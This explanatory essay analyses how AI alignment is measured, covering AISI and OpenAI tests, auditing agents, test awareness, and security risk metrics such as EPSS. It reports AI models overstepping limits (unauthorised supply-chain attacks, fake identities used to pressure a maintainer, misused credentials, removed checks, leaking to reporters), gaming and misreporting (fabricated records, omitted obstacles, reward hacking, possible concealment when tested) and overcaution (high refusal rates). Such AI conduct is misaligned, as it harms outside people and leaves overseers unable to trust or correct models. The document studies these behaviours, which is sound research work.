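AISI tested a temptation similar to the one in OpenAI's planted-target test and got a very different result. It ran the test partly because of real incidents. AISI had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Of the 19 actions AISI counted, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from Sol, which was running with its misuse filters switched off. The worst was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an agent tried to slip harmful code into open-source software that other people would install. The agent invented online identities to pressure the software's maintainer, who refused the code.

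AISI's new evaluation simulates such a case. A model faces a difficult hacking challenge after earlier attempts have failed, and somebody seems to have left the internet connection on by accident. Nothing the model does can reach a real system, because other language models write all the responses it receives. The system card reports that Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12.0 per cent) when the instructions did not mention the internet. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. This small change of wording cut the rate by a factor of 30, although the upper bound on the true rate is about 1.3 per cent.

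AISI published its own account on 28 September, with higher figures. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives them as 29.2 per cent of runs for Astra, 6.3 per cent for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, an older model. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference from the card. At a true rate of 29.2 per cent, 499 runs would produce about 146 attacks, and a result as low as 60 would be extremely rare. A looser definition doesn't seem to explain it either. AISI's figure counts only completed supply-chain attacks, whereas the card's appears to include other malicious actions, so AISI's should if anything be lower.

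AISI probably changed something between the two sets of runs, such as the scenario, the model's settings or the selection of cases. According to the card, AISI was still running follow-up experiments in September. In both accounts, clearer instructions made the attacks rare but did not end them. When the instructions left the matter open, Astra attacked in roughly an eighth to three-tenths of runs, depending on the version of the test.

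The two models' order reversed between the tests, which is harder to explain. Sol attacked the planted targets in more than half of its runs in OpenAI's test and Astra never did, but Astra completed attacks more than four times as often as Sol in AISI's simulation. Yet in both tests, the models faced a very hard hacking problem and had an unauthorised shortcut available.

Skill may explain some of this. Sol was much the weaker attacker on the Zero Energy network, and a model without enough skill can't complete a supply-chain attack even if it is willing to. Astra may also have learned to leave the equipment around a test alone without learning to do the same with strangers' software. OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during training, though it says it built no training environments to match the planted-target test. Astra also sometimes noticed errors in AISI's simulation,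 and may have attacked because it thought nothing was real.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. An evaluator who cared most about whether a model consults people would rank Astra above Sol, even though Astra ranks below Sol for attacks on the same transcripts.

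| Failure, as a percentage of runs or tasks | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a planted target (OpenAI) | 55.4 | 0 |
| Following improper instructions on a message board (OpenAI) | 52 | 0 |
| Trying to get round a blocked command (OpenAI) | 5 | 0 |
| Falsifying labels in a research task (Apollo) | 36 | 0.17 |
| Bad outcome in office work, with confirmation policy (OpenAI) | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Bad outcome in office work, without the policy (OpenAI) | 18.8 | 3.4 |
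| Working around a warning (OpenAI) | 64 | 19 |
| Completing a supply-chain attack (AISI, later figures) | 6.3 | 29.2 |

Astra's failure rate ranges from zero to 29.2 per cent, depending on the test. Calculating a single overall rate would require knowing how often each test's conditions occur in use. Most of these tests deliberately seek out conditions where failure is more likely, so their average would be a poor guide to how often Astra fails in ordinary work.

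### A later model with similar scores

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The newsletter thezvi quotes the model's system card as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". For example, a model might tell a programmer that a repair is finished without mentioning that two of the checks never ran. OpenAI also found that both models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests.

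The newer model matches the older one on most tests and does worse on reporting obstacles, so OpenAI's summary gives no reason to call it more aligned. Thezvi goes further and argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the challenge grows with each model. The scores alone can't show this, since they measure how often a model fails but not how much harm each failure does. But the concern is reasonable, because GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in little more than a third of the time GPT-6 Astra took. If both models misbehave equally often, the newer one can probably do more damage each time.

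Gray Swan, the outside company that ran the hidden-instruction tests on GPT-6 Astra, also measures how often models "reward hack", which means getting a high score without doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 0.8 per cent for the new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, over 25 scenarios, the lowest in Gray Swan's comparison. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8 per cent.

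With 25 scenarios, a single one could account for the 3.3-point gap that Gray Swan found between OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude. One scenario that Claude always failed and GPT-6.2 Astra always passed would create a gap of 4 points. The gap to Gemini 3.8 Flash is about 62 points, which would take at least 16 such scenarios.

### Agents that search for bad behaviour

A fixed test can only measure failures that somebody has thought of. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that when OpenAI staff began to use a model built for very long tasks, it failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures and improved its monitoring before letting some staff use the model again.

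Developers now look for such surprises earlier by using auditing agents, which are models that try to make another model misbehave. An auditing agent typically starts from a short instruction, such as "see whether the model will hide a mistake", and invents a situation to fit. It then plays the user, often simulates the tools as well, and adapts to what the other model does. A third model or a person then reads the conversation and grades it.

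OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) lists adversarial auditing as one of three methods, alongside fixed tests and monitoring models during training and use. According to Infobae, OpenAI gives its auditing agents a lot of computing power. The agents have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were delaying the work, tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, and fabricated records without telling the user.

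Like a successful penetration test, each of these findings proves that something can happen but doesn't show how often. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も* also notes this limit in its summary of OpenAI's post. Suppose a model fabricates data in one in five conversations where a deadline is close, a file is missing and nobody is supervising, and never otherwise. If one real conversation in 20,000 meets all three conditions, users will see the behaviour once in 100,000 conversations. An auditing agent that discovers the combination will keep returning to it and may report a rate of 20 per cent, which is correct for the conversations it created but 20,000 times the rate in real use.

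An auditor can also make the reverse error. If it never tries the right combination, it will report nothing, even if that combination is common in an industry it knows little about.

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models with their own evaluation methods. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports Anthropic's half. Anthropic's auditing agent, a version of Claude Opus 4, started from 250 short prompts. For each model, Anthropic collected about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 also graded the results, without knowing which model it was grading unless the model identified itself.

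In one conversation the auditor put OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in charge of a city's water during a drought. GPT-4.1 found that luxury hotels were getting over 200 times as much water per person as the slums. The auditor had told it that such systems work with full autonomy. After GPT-4.1 wrote in its notes about alerting the public, the auditor added a list of press contacts to the files, and GPT-4.1 emailed the reporters. Bowman and colleagues call this list "somewhat gratuitous". The conversation shows that GPT-4.1 would leak documents under these conditions, but a real water company is unlikely to create them.

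Bowman and colleagues state that the absolute values of their scores "are not meaningful", because they depend heavily on a fairly arbitrary set of starting prompts. They put more trust in clear differences between models. OpenAI's o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with plainly harmful requests. An audit can therefore support a ranking of models, provided that each faces the same auditor, prompts and budget. Even then, an auditor that adapts to the replies will have a different conversation with each model.

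In the exercise, two teams also examined the same models. Anthropic's audit found Claude Opus 4 among the worst for encouraging users who seemed to hold delusional beliefs, and slightly more likely than the other models to report wrongdoing to outsiders. OpenAI's own tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 found other faults. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time in tests of factual accuracy, and that certain jailbreaks worked better on them than on OpenAI's models. The two companies looked for different things, and their findings don't contradict each other. But a customer who read only one of the reports would have had a different idea of what was wrong with Claude depending on which one they read.

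## Models that recognise they are being tested

Tests and audits are a good guide to how a model behaves in real work only if it behaves much the same way when it is being tested. Engineers can usually take this for granted with ordinary software. A payroll program computes the same wages from the same hours whether or not anyone is checking. Its makers may tune it to do well on a benchmark, but the program can't detect that someone is running one.

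The nearest precedent in computer security is malware. Analysts run a suspicious file on an isolated machine and watch what it does. Some malware first checks for signs of a test machine, such as a mouse that never moves or a disk with no personal files, and does nothing harmful if it finds them. But a programmer wrote that check, so an analyst can look for it in the code or disguise the machine to get past it. An AI model's habit of behaving differently in tests would normally come from training, so there would be no line of code to look for. AI developers also have to consider whether each capable model has this habit, whereas buyers of payroll software seldom need to ask whether it is malware.

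Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. It can make a model seem more or less aligned than it is. OpenAI warns in Astra's system card that good behaviour may not reflect true alignment when a model suspects a test, and that careless behaviour may come from a mistaken belief that nothing in the setting is real.

Infobae reports that OpenAI finds each generation of models better at spotting made-up data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools and obstacles that look designed to provoke a reaction. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones in a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

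### How often models notice

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can search that text for remarks about being tested. OpenAI did this in its simulation of past coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of runs and Sol's in 2.8 per cent.

The difference could undermine OpenAI's claim that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. If Astra behaved better only when it noticed the simulation, the improvement would disappear in real use. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model had voiced awareness of the simulation. Astra still drew about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53 per cent fewer over all 54,218 tasks. The rise means little because the counts were small. Over all the tasks, Astra drew 34 serious flags and Sol drew 73, and counts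 of 30 and 70 would be enough to give 57 per cent. But the gap did not shrink, so the runs with voiced awareness can't have produced it.

Another way to measure awareness is to ask the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that a model asked whether it was in a test recognised standard safety tests 98.9 to 100 per cent of the time. A model that always answered yes would also score 100 per cent, so the figure has to be compared with the model's answers about real conversations. Asking may also prompt a suspicion the model would not otherwise have had. Astra voiced awareness in almost a tenth of its replayed coding tasks, so The Decoder's statement that models do not realise they are in a test when developers replay real conversations is no longer quite true.

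OpenAI also measured how realistic its simulation was. It showed Sol pairs of runs, one from the original records and one that Astra had produced in the simulation, and asked which was real. Sol picked the simulated run as real 42.6 per cent of the time. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, so Sol did only slightly better than chance. This suggests the simulation was realistic, but Astra might have been a better judge, since it voiced suspicion more than three times as often as Sol.

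Models recognise invented scenarios as tests far more often than they do replayed work. Apollo Research found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the maximum. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7 per cent of samples at the very high setting.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

The share of runs in which a model says it is being tested equals the share in which it notices the test, multiplied by how often it writes that down when it notices. A change in the measured share could therefore come from either factor. Counts of reported software flaws have the same weakness, because they depend on both how many flaws exist and what fraction of them people report.

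According to Forkast, Apollo found that Sol voiced awareness of being tested in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have noticed fewer tests, or it may have mentioned them less often when it did. A model would score 16 per cent if it noticed 40 per cent of tests and mentioned 40 per cent of those, or if it noticed 80 per cent and mentioned 20 per cent of those. Apollo's figures for GPT-5.5 are 43 per cent in one assessment and 27.7 per cent in another, so the measure also depends on the version and the conditions.

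How often a model says it is being tested is therefore a lower bound on how often it recognises a test, and the true rate may be much higher. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor models, partly by reading their reasoning, are weakening. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic warns in its 2026 Risk Report that its own models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

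*The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* suggests that models' written reasoning misses something that affects their behaviour. The study used prompts that Apollo had labelled as tests or ordinary use. Six models from four companies refused the test prompts more often, by 7.5 to 13.0 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant for five of them after correction for multiple comparisons. Over 32,170 runs, test-like cues in the prompt predicted changes in refusals more reliably than anything the models wrote about being tested. This fits the idea that models respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. But the test prompts may also contain more dangerous requests, which a model should refuse whether or not it is being tested.

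The lower bound needs one correction, because models sometimes say they are being tested when they are doing real work. Infobae reports that Hsu and Arnesen compared the Respecting Warnings test with real programming work, and that the six models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

### Changing what a model notices

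These comparisons don't show that awareness causes a change in behaviour. To test that, researchers have to change a model's awareness while keeping the task the same. Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It looked inside the network for features, patterns of activity that correspond roughly to concepts. Some features that had grown stronger during training were associated with "fake or suspicious content" and with discussions of AI safety. Anthropic then suppressed such features and watched what the model did.

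According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, suppressing the features reduced the model's voiced awareness of being tested from 80 per cent to between 0 and 40 per cent, depending on the feature. Misaligned behaviour rose from 0 per cent to between 1 and 9 per cent. The original zero was therefore partly due to the model's awareness, and a developer who relied on it would have been too optimistic. The model still behaved well at least 91 per cent of the time, so most of its good behaviour did not depend on those features. Suppressing them could also have disturbed the model's judgement in other ways, in which case awareness accounts for only part of the rise.

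Training can also change a model's awareness of being tested when developers are trying to change something else. In 2025, OpenAI trained versions of its models o3 and o4-mini to reason about a written rule against scheming before they acted. The rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task, fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. OpenAI cautioned that something other than better behaviour may have contributed to these results.

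Longterm Wiki reports that o3's evaluation awareness rose from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent with this training. If that figure comes from the same tests, voiced awareness can explain only part of the 12.6 percentage point fall in covert actions. The trained model voiced awareness in only 4.5 per cent of runs, so at most about a third of the fall could have happened in those runs. Unvoiced awareness could account for more. A commenter on *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* thinks o3's safety training may have worked mostly for the right reasons, but that o3 had also partly learned to behave differently when it recognised an alignment test. The commenter adds that o3 still games its tasks in real use.

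Researchers use the broader term metagaming for reasoning about how one will be graded, rewarded or monitored. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) argue that metagaming makes behaviour harder to interpret and that researchers should study it while current models still make this possible. A model can metagame without believing that it is in a safety test. For example, a programming model might reason about which hidden checks will decide whether its repair counts as correct, and then fix only what those checks cover.

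Developers can also try to make the test less recognisable. Longterm Wiki reports that version 2.0 of Petri, a tool for running automated audits, reduced models' awareness of being tested by 47.3 per cent with a classifier that judges how realistic a scenario looks. Anthropic now bases some scenarios on records of its staff's work with models, according to Business Standard. Such improvements may not last, since a scenario that fools one generation of models may look artificial to the next. They also make it harder to compare generations. If a new model scores better than an old one on the same test, it may behave better or just recognise the test more often.

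### Worse in the test than at work

In Hsu and Arnesen's study, all six models respected warnings less often in the test than at work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. OpenAI drew on this study in December 2026 when it described how it measures alignment. OpenAI says models that metagame a lot respect warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, and calls this "somewhat surprising".

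A likely explanation is that the models misjudged what the test was for. Infobae reports that models respected warnings in 61.3 per cent of attempts when they inferred that the test was about respecting them, compared with 22.8 per cent when they guessed that it was about resisting an attacker's hidden instructions (prompt injection). A model that takes an "access denied" message for an attacker's trick may think it has to ignore the message to pass the test.

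These guesses were not randomly assigned, so they may not have caused the whole difference. For example, the odd wording of some warnings may have made them both look like an attack and easy to disregard. But the 38.5-point gap is large, and OpenAI says its own experiments also suggest that what a model thinks a test is for helps explain why test results differ from production.

OpenAI also found that models which did better in the test tended to do better in production. A test can therefore rank models correctly by how often they misbehave, as an ordinal scale would, even if its estimates of the rates are wrong.

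How well a test's ranking of models holds in production depends on how much the gap between test and production varies from model to model. Suppose model A respects 40 per cent of warnings in the test and model B respects 60 per cent. If A's rate rises by 37.4 points in production and B's by 10.2, A will respect 77.4 per cent and B only 70.2, so the test will have ranked them wrongly. If gaps can fall anywhere in the range that Hsu and Arnesen found, a difference in test scores guarantees the order only if it exceeds 27.2 points, the width of that range.

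Astra and Sol are further apart than that. In this test, Sol respected the warning in 36 per cent of runs and Astra in 81 per cent. If both models' gaps lie within the same range, Sol would respect between 46 and 73 per cent of warnings in real work and Astra at least 91 per cent, so Astra would still do better. The size of its lead is much less certain. Sol failed 3.4 times as often as Astra in the test, but in real work it could fail about three times as often, or far more than that if Astra hardly ever fails.

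This is encouraging for developers who want to compare their own models. It is weaker support for comparing models from different companies, because the study covered only six models, all in OpenAI's programming tool. Another company's models might guess a test's purpose differently, and their gaps might fall outside the range.

A developer also cannot correct for awareness by adding a fixed amount to every score. The Respecting Warnings test made models look worse than they were, while the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that awareness made that model look better. A model has little to hide in the mostly low-stakes situations of Respecting Warnings. But a model with aims its developer would want to remove would have a reason to behave better in tests than elsewhere, so its place in a ranking could be wrong as well as its score.

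### The dispute over Astra's zero

Astra never attacked the planted targets in OpenAI's test, while Sol attacked them in more than half of its runs. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, finds Astra's result more alarming than reassuring. Until now, misaligned models have misbehaved even when they were almost certain to be caught, which has given people early warnings. He argues that a model that suddenly stops misbehaving in exactly those situations may have learned to wait until it can get away with it.

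Some readers objected that Mowshowitz would have treated any result as bad news, and that someone who does this has stopped learning from evidence. Mowshowitz denies this, saying that a fall of up to about 50 to 75 per cent, in line with the other evidence about Astra, would have been good news, and that suspicion should grow only as the rate falls further towards zero.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, helps to sort this out. For each explanation H of a result D,

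P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D).

Here P(H) is the probability of the explanation before the test, P(D | H) is the probability of the result if the explanation is true, and P(D) is the overall probability of the result.

Astra may have genuinely learned to leave such targets alone, it may be concealing a willingness to attack them, or it may be unchanged from Sol. In this illustration, the probabilities of these explanations before the test are 45, 5 and 50 per cent respectively, and the figures below are also illustrative. A genuinely improved model would probably still attack them occasionally, so it has a 30 per cent chance of making no attacks, a 60 per cent chance of making far fewer than Sol and a 10 per cent chance of making about as many. A concealing model that recognises the test has a 90 per cent chance of making no attacks and a 10 per cent chance of making far fewer than Sol.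 An unchanged model is certain to make some attacks, with a 10 per cent chance of making far fewer than Sol and a 90 per cent chance of making about as many.

The overall chance of no attacks is then 0.45 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0 = 0.18. The genuine explanation contributes 0.135 of this, or 75 per cent, and concealment the other 25 per cent. The same calculation gives the remaining rows.

| Result (illustrative) | Chance of this result | Genuine | Concealing | Unchanged |
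|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | – | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| No attacks | 18% | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Far fewer than Sol | 32.5% | 83% | 2% | 15% |
| About as many as Sol | 49.5% | 9% | 0% | 91% |

With these figures, a zero makes concealment five times as likely as before, as Mowshowitz fears. The other side of the dispute is right that a zero also makes genuine improvement more likely. Its probability rises from 45 to 75 per cent, because a zero rules out the possibility that Astra is no better than Sol.

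The objection about learning from evidence can also be stated mathematically. The average probability of concealment across the three possible results, weighted by the chance of each, must equal the original 5 per cent. So if a zero raises suspicion of concealment, some other result must lower it, and it would be a mistake to become more suspicious whatever happened. Mowshowitz's stated view meets this condition, since a moderate fall in attacks would have reduced the suspicion.

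A clean record favours genuine improvement over concealment only if genuine improvement makes that result more likely than concealment does. A concealing model that is sure to recognise the test will almost certainly produce a clean record, so the result can't usefully distinguish the two. If a concealing model can't tell that it is being tested, it will probably attack. If this reduces its chance of a clean record from 90 to 10 per cent, a clean record lowers the probability of concealment from 5 to under 4 per cent and raises that of genuine improvement to 96 per cent.

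Whether the zero is bad news overall depends on harm as well as probability. A concealing model may do more damage than an unchanged one, because people will trust it with more. In the original example, if a concealing model is k times as harmful as an unchanged one, the expected harm is 0.50 + 0.05k before the test and 0.25k after a zero. The zero therefore raises the expected harm if k is more than 2.5 and lowers it if k is less.

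The evidence on whether Astra recognised the planted targets is mixed. OpenAI had a monitoring model read the reasoning for signs of metagaming, and it found much more in this test than in simulated coding work. According to OpenAI's card, Astra seems to have reasoned largely about whether the task was deliberately impossible, while Sol also reasoned about how the trap was built. Astra therefore appears to have been less suspicious of the targets than Sol was, but this relies on what Astra wrote down, and a model that was concealing something would have a reason to leave such thoughts out.

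In AISI's simulation, Astra attacked outside targets even though it frequently considered in its reasoning that the setting might be simulated. This is evidence against a general habit of concealment, because a model that hid such behaviour whenever it suspected a test should have held back. AISI does not know how far the suspicion influenced the attacks. If Astra attacked only because it had correctly worked out that the targets were fake, the attacks would be weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones. They would still be a concern, because models can mistake real systems for simulated ones. AISI notes that this happened in earlier incidents, when models from other developers wrote that parts of their surroundings were simulated before taking unauthorised actions.

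OpenAI could get better evidence by repeating the planted-target test while suppressing features linked to evaluation awareness, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If Astra then began to attack, and suppressing unrelated features did not have the same effect, the original result of zero attacks would look much more like concealment. If Astra still never attacked, concealment would become less likely, because a model that no longer recognised the test would have lost its reason to hold back.

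## Records from systems in use

Records of ordinary use avoid the problem that a model may notice it is being tested. They also provide the closest thing security has to a real scale. A rate such as two break-ins per thousand computers a year is on a ratio scale, and we can use it directly to calculate expected loss. But the rate depends on who attacked the system, what people used it for and which incidents anybody noticed, as well as on the system itself.

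### Intrusions on 260,000 computers

*A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (Holm, 2014) analysed real intrusions that defenders had detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years, whereas laboratory studies of time-to-compromise had to recruit attackers. Holm tested the common assumption that intrusions arrive at random at a constant rate, which would mean that the times between them follow an exponential distribution.

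Two other distributions fitted significantly better, a log-normal distribution for the times between intrusions and a Pareto distribution for the time until a computer's first intrusion. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. In a Pareto distribution, the share of computers still without an intrusion after t days is (m/t)ᵃ, where m is the shortest possible time and a determines how quickly the share falls.

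The choice of distribution matters most for long periods. Suppose that half of a company's 1,000 computers have had an intrusion after 100 days and three-quarters after 200. At a constant rate, about one computer would still be untouched after 1,000 days. With a Pareto distribution that agrees at 100 and 200 days (m = 50 and a = 1), 50 computers would still be untouched. The mean time to a first intrusion under that Pareto distribution would be infinite, because a few computers last so long, so the median of 100 days would be a better figure to quote.

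Differences between users could produce this pattern even if computers don't get harder to break into as they age. If careless users have an intrusion every month and careful ones every ten years, the careless users soon leave the group that has had none. The average rate among the rest then falls, although nobody's habits have changed. Holm also found that the time to the next intrusion tended to shorten with each one a computer had suffered. The same mixture of users could explain that, though attackers may also return to machines they know. Either way, an average for the whole company would describe few of its computers. The data also omit undetected intrusions, which probably include the most skilful ones.

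### A probability for each flaw

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) also uses records of real attacks, but it makes a forecast for each published software flaw. The score is the probability that somebody will try to exploit the flaw within the next 30 days. FIRST, an association of security response teams, runs both EPSS and CVSS, the severity scale. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* dates the first public daily scores to January 2021.

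Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, describe the third version. Four organisations with worldwide sensor networks supplied records of the days on which somebody tried to exploit each flaw. Between July 2016 and December 2022 the sensors detected attempts on 12,243 of the 192,035 published flaws, or 6.4 per cent. A machine-learning program then looked for patterns linking these attempts to 1,477 properties of the flaws, such as the supplier, the flaw's age and whether anyone had published code that exploits it.

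Using EPSS scores to choose which flaws to repair saves a lot of work. In a test on data from December 2022, a company that repaired every flaw rated 7 or higher on the severity scale would have covered 82 per cent of the flaws that attackers tried to exploit that month, but it would have had to repair 58 per cent of all published flaws. With EPSS, it could have covered the same share by repairing 7.3 per cent of published flaws.

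A forecast is well calibrated if events given a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time. To check this, Jacobs and colleagues trained their model on data up to the end of October 2022, scored every flaw as it stood on 1 December and waited 30 days. They grouped the flaws by score and, for each group, plotted the predicted share that attackers would try to exploit against the actual share. The points lay close to the diagonal, where predictions and results are equal.

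They also calculated the Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the attack happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and the worst possible score is 1. EPSS scored 0.0162, which Jacobs and colleagues call "objectively very low". But a low score is easy to get when events are rare. Attackers tried to exploit almost 8,000 flaws that month, about 4.2 per cent of the total. Giving every flaw a 4.2 per cent chance would score about 0.040 and be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't show which flaws were more likely to be attacked. EPSS cut that error by about 60 per cent, which is a real achievement and a better measure of its skill than how far its score is from 1.

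This is much closer to a thermometer than CVSS is, because anybody with the attack records can check the forecasts. However, EPSS rates flaws and not systems. Jacobs and colleagues suggest combining the scores of all the flaws on a laptop or in a whole company. If the flaws are independent, the chance that attackers will try at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)… .

For a server with ten flaws at 5 per cent each, this gives 40 per cent. But that is the chance that somebody, somewhere in the world, will try to exploit at least one of these flaws. EPSS counts failed attempts, including those on machines that don't have the flaw. Like the basic CVSS score, it doesn't reflect where the software runs. As *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out, it also leaves out a site's own defences and the harm a successful attack would do.

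EPSS covers only flaws in the public catalogue, so a fully repaired server would score zero. Residual risk is the part it leaves out.

Extending the forecast over a longer period causes another difficulty. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) converts a 30-day score p into a yearly one with the formula 1 − (1 − p)^(365/30), which turns 5 per cent into 46 per cent. The formula assumes that a flaw's chance of being attacked in a given month does not depend on whether it was attacked before. But attackers evidently return to the same flaws, since the EPSS data contain 6.4 million observations of attacks, each of one flaw on one day, which averages more than 500 days per exploited flaw. For 100 flaws scored at 5 per cent, the formula predicts that 46 will be attacked within a year, but if attackers keep using the same five, only those five will be.

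The sensors also limit the scores. They detect only the attacks they have been programmed to recognise, and most of them monitor machines that face the internet, so they are less suited to detecting attacks on medical devices or factory equipment. A member of the group that advises on EPSS, writing for CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to software flaws, accepts that the scores are genuine probabilities but calls the process behind them opaque. The critic also warns that the firms donating the data could stop at any time.

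### Why better-protected firms can report more attacks

A company deciding what to spend on security needs to know how likely incidents are at similar companies and how much they cost. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2026) reports a median loss of almost $3 million per incident, up from $190,000. The yearly chance of an incident more than doubled for firms below $1 billion in size and halved for those above $100 billion.

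Figures for recorded losses are hard to interpret. In *SoK*, Woods and Böhme (2021) reviewed earlier studies of cyber harm and found that neither typical nor extreme losses were exceptional, that researchers disagreed about whether data breaches were becoming more frequent, and that stock markets were reacting less severely to incidents over time. Losses may have risen since then, but the median recorded loss can also rise because small incidents are no longer recorded, even if no incident has become more expensive.

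Woods and Böhme were more interested in whether defences work. They showed that simple comparisons can give absurd results, with firms that spend more on security or install more updates suffering more compromises. This can happen when attractive targets protect themselves better. Suppose that strong defences halve any firm's risk, and that 800 of 1,000 banks have them but only 200 of 1,000 bakeries do. Each year attackers break into 40 per cent of the weakly defended banks and 20 per cent of the strongly defended ones. For bakeries, the figures are 5 and 2.5 per cent. The 1,000 strongly defended firms then suffer 165 break-ins, and the 1,000 weakly defended ones suffer 120.

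Woods and Böhme propose treating security, threat and exposure as separate hidden quantities that can only be measured indirectly, through indicators. After accounting for threat and exposure, they found that security does help explain who gets compromised, especially in studies that use several indicators of security.

Timing can mislead in the same way, because many firms buy protection just after an attack. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues encountered this problem in an official survey of Israeli businesses, where firms with more precautions reported more incidents. Firms were asked which of 20 precautions they took and whether they had had to handle an attack in the past 12 months.

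To estimate the precautions' effect, the researchers needed an instrumental variable, which is something that made firms take more precautions but affected incidents in no other way. The Israeli government had issued security guidance in June 2017, and 993 firms in the survey knew about it. Those that said they had fully implemented it took 15.8 precautions on average, compared with 14.7 for the rest, and 42 per cent of them had handled an incident, compared with 49 per cent of the rest. Dividing the 7-point difference in incidents by the 1.1 extra precautions gives a rough estimate that each precaution lowers the chance of an incident by about 6 points.

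Gandal and colleagues also controlled for size, industry and internet use, and the benefit remained. For the riskiest firms (large, high-revenue firms that sold online and used cloud services), they estimate that six basic precautions cut the yearly chance of an incident from 80 to 42 per cent.

That estimate depends on the guidance having no other effect. A firm that works through more than 140 pages of government advice probably also has careful staff, who may prevent attacks in ways that the 20 questions missed. This would exaggerate the benefit of the precautions. But the survey would also hide some of the benefit, because it counted attempts that security staff dealt with as well as successful break-ins, and because a firm that never notices attacks has none to report. The 42 per cent is therefore not the chance of a successful break-in, though precautions probably help.

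### Replaying old conversations with a new model

AI developers can make the same mistake when they compare misbehaviour rates in actual use. If customers give a new model harder work than they gave the old one, it may misbehave more often even if it is better aligned. Developers can correct for this by giving last month's tasks to the new model. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation and described it in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (16 June 2026). Security teams have no equivalent, because nobody can make last year's criminals attack this year's defences in exactly the same circumstances.

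Suppose somebody has asked ChatGPT five questions in one conversation. After removing details that identify the user, OpenAI picks a question at random, say the third. It keeps the conversation up to and including that question and deletes the rest, including the old model's answer. The new model then writes its own answer. An automated audit searches the new answers for previously unseen kinds of misbehaviour, and OpenAI adds any that matter to its list. OpenAI then finalizes the instructions for a grading model, which counts how many answers show each kind of misbehaviour on the list. The resulting rates are the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in use. After release, the same grader checks answers that the new model has given to real users, and OpenAI compares the two sets of rates.

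OpenAI tried this for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or lying about using a tool, on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

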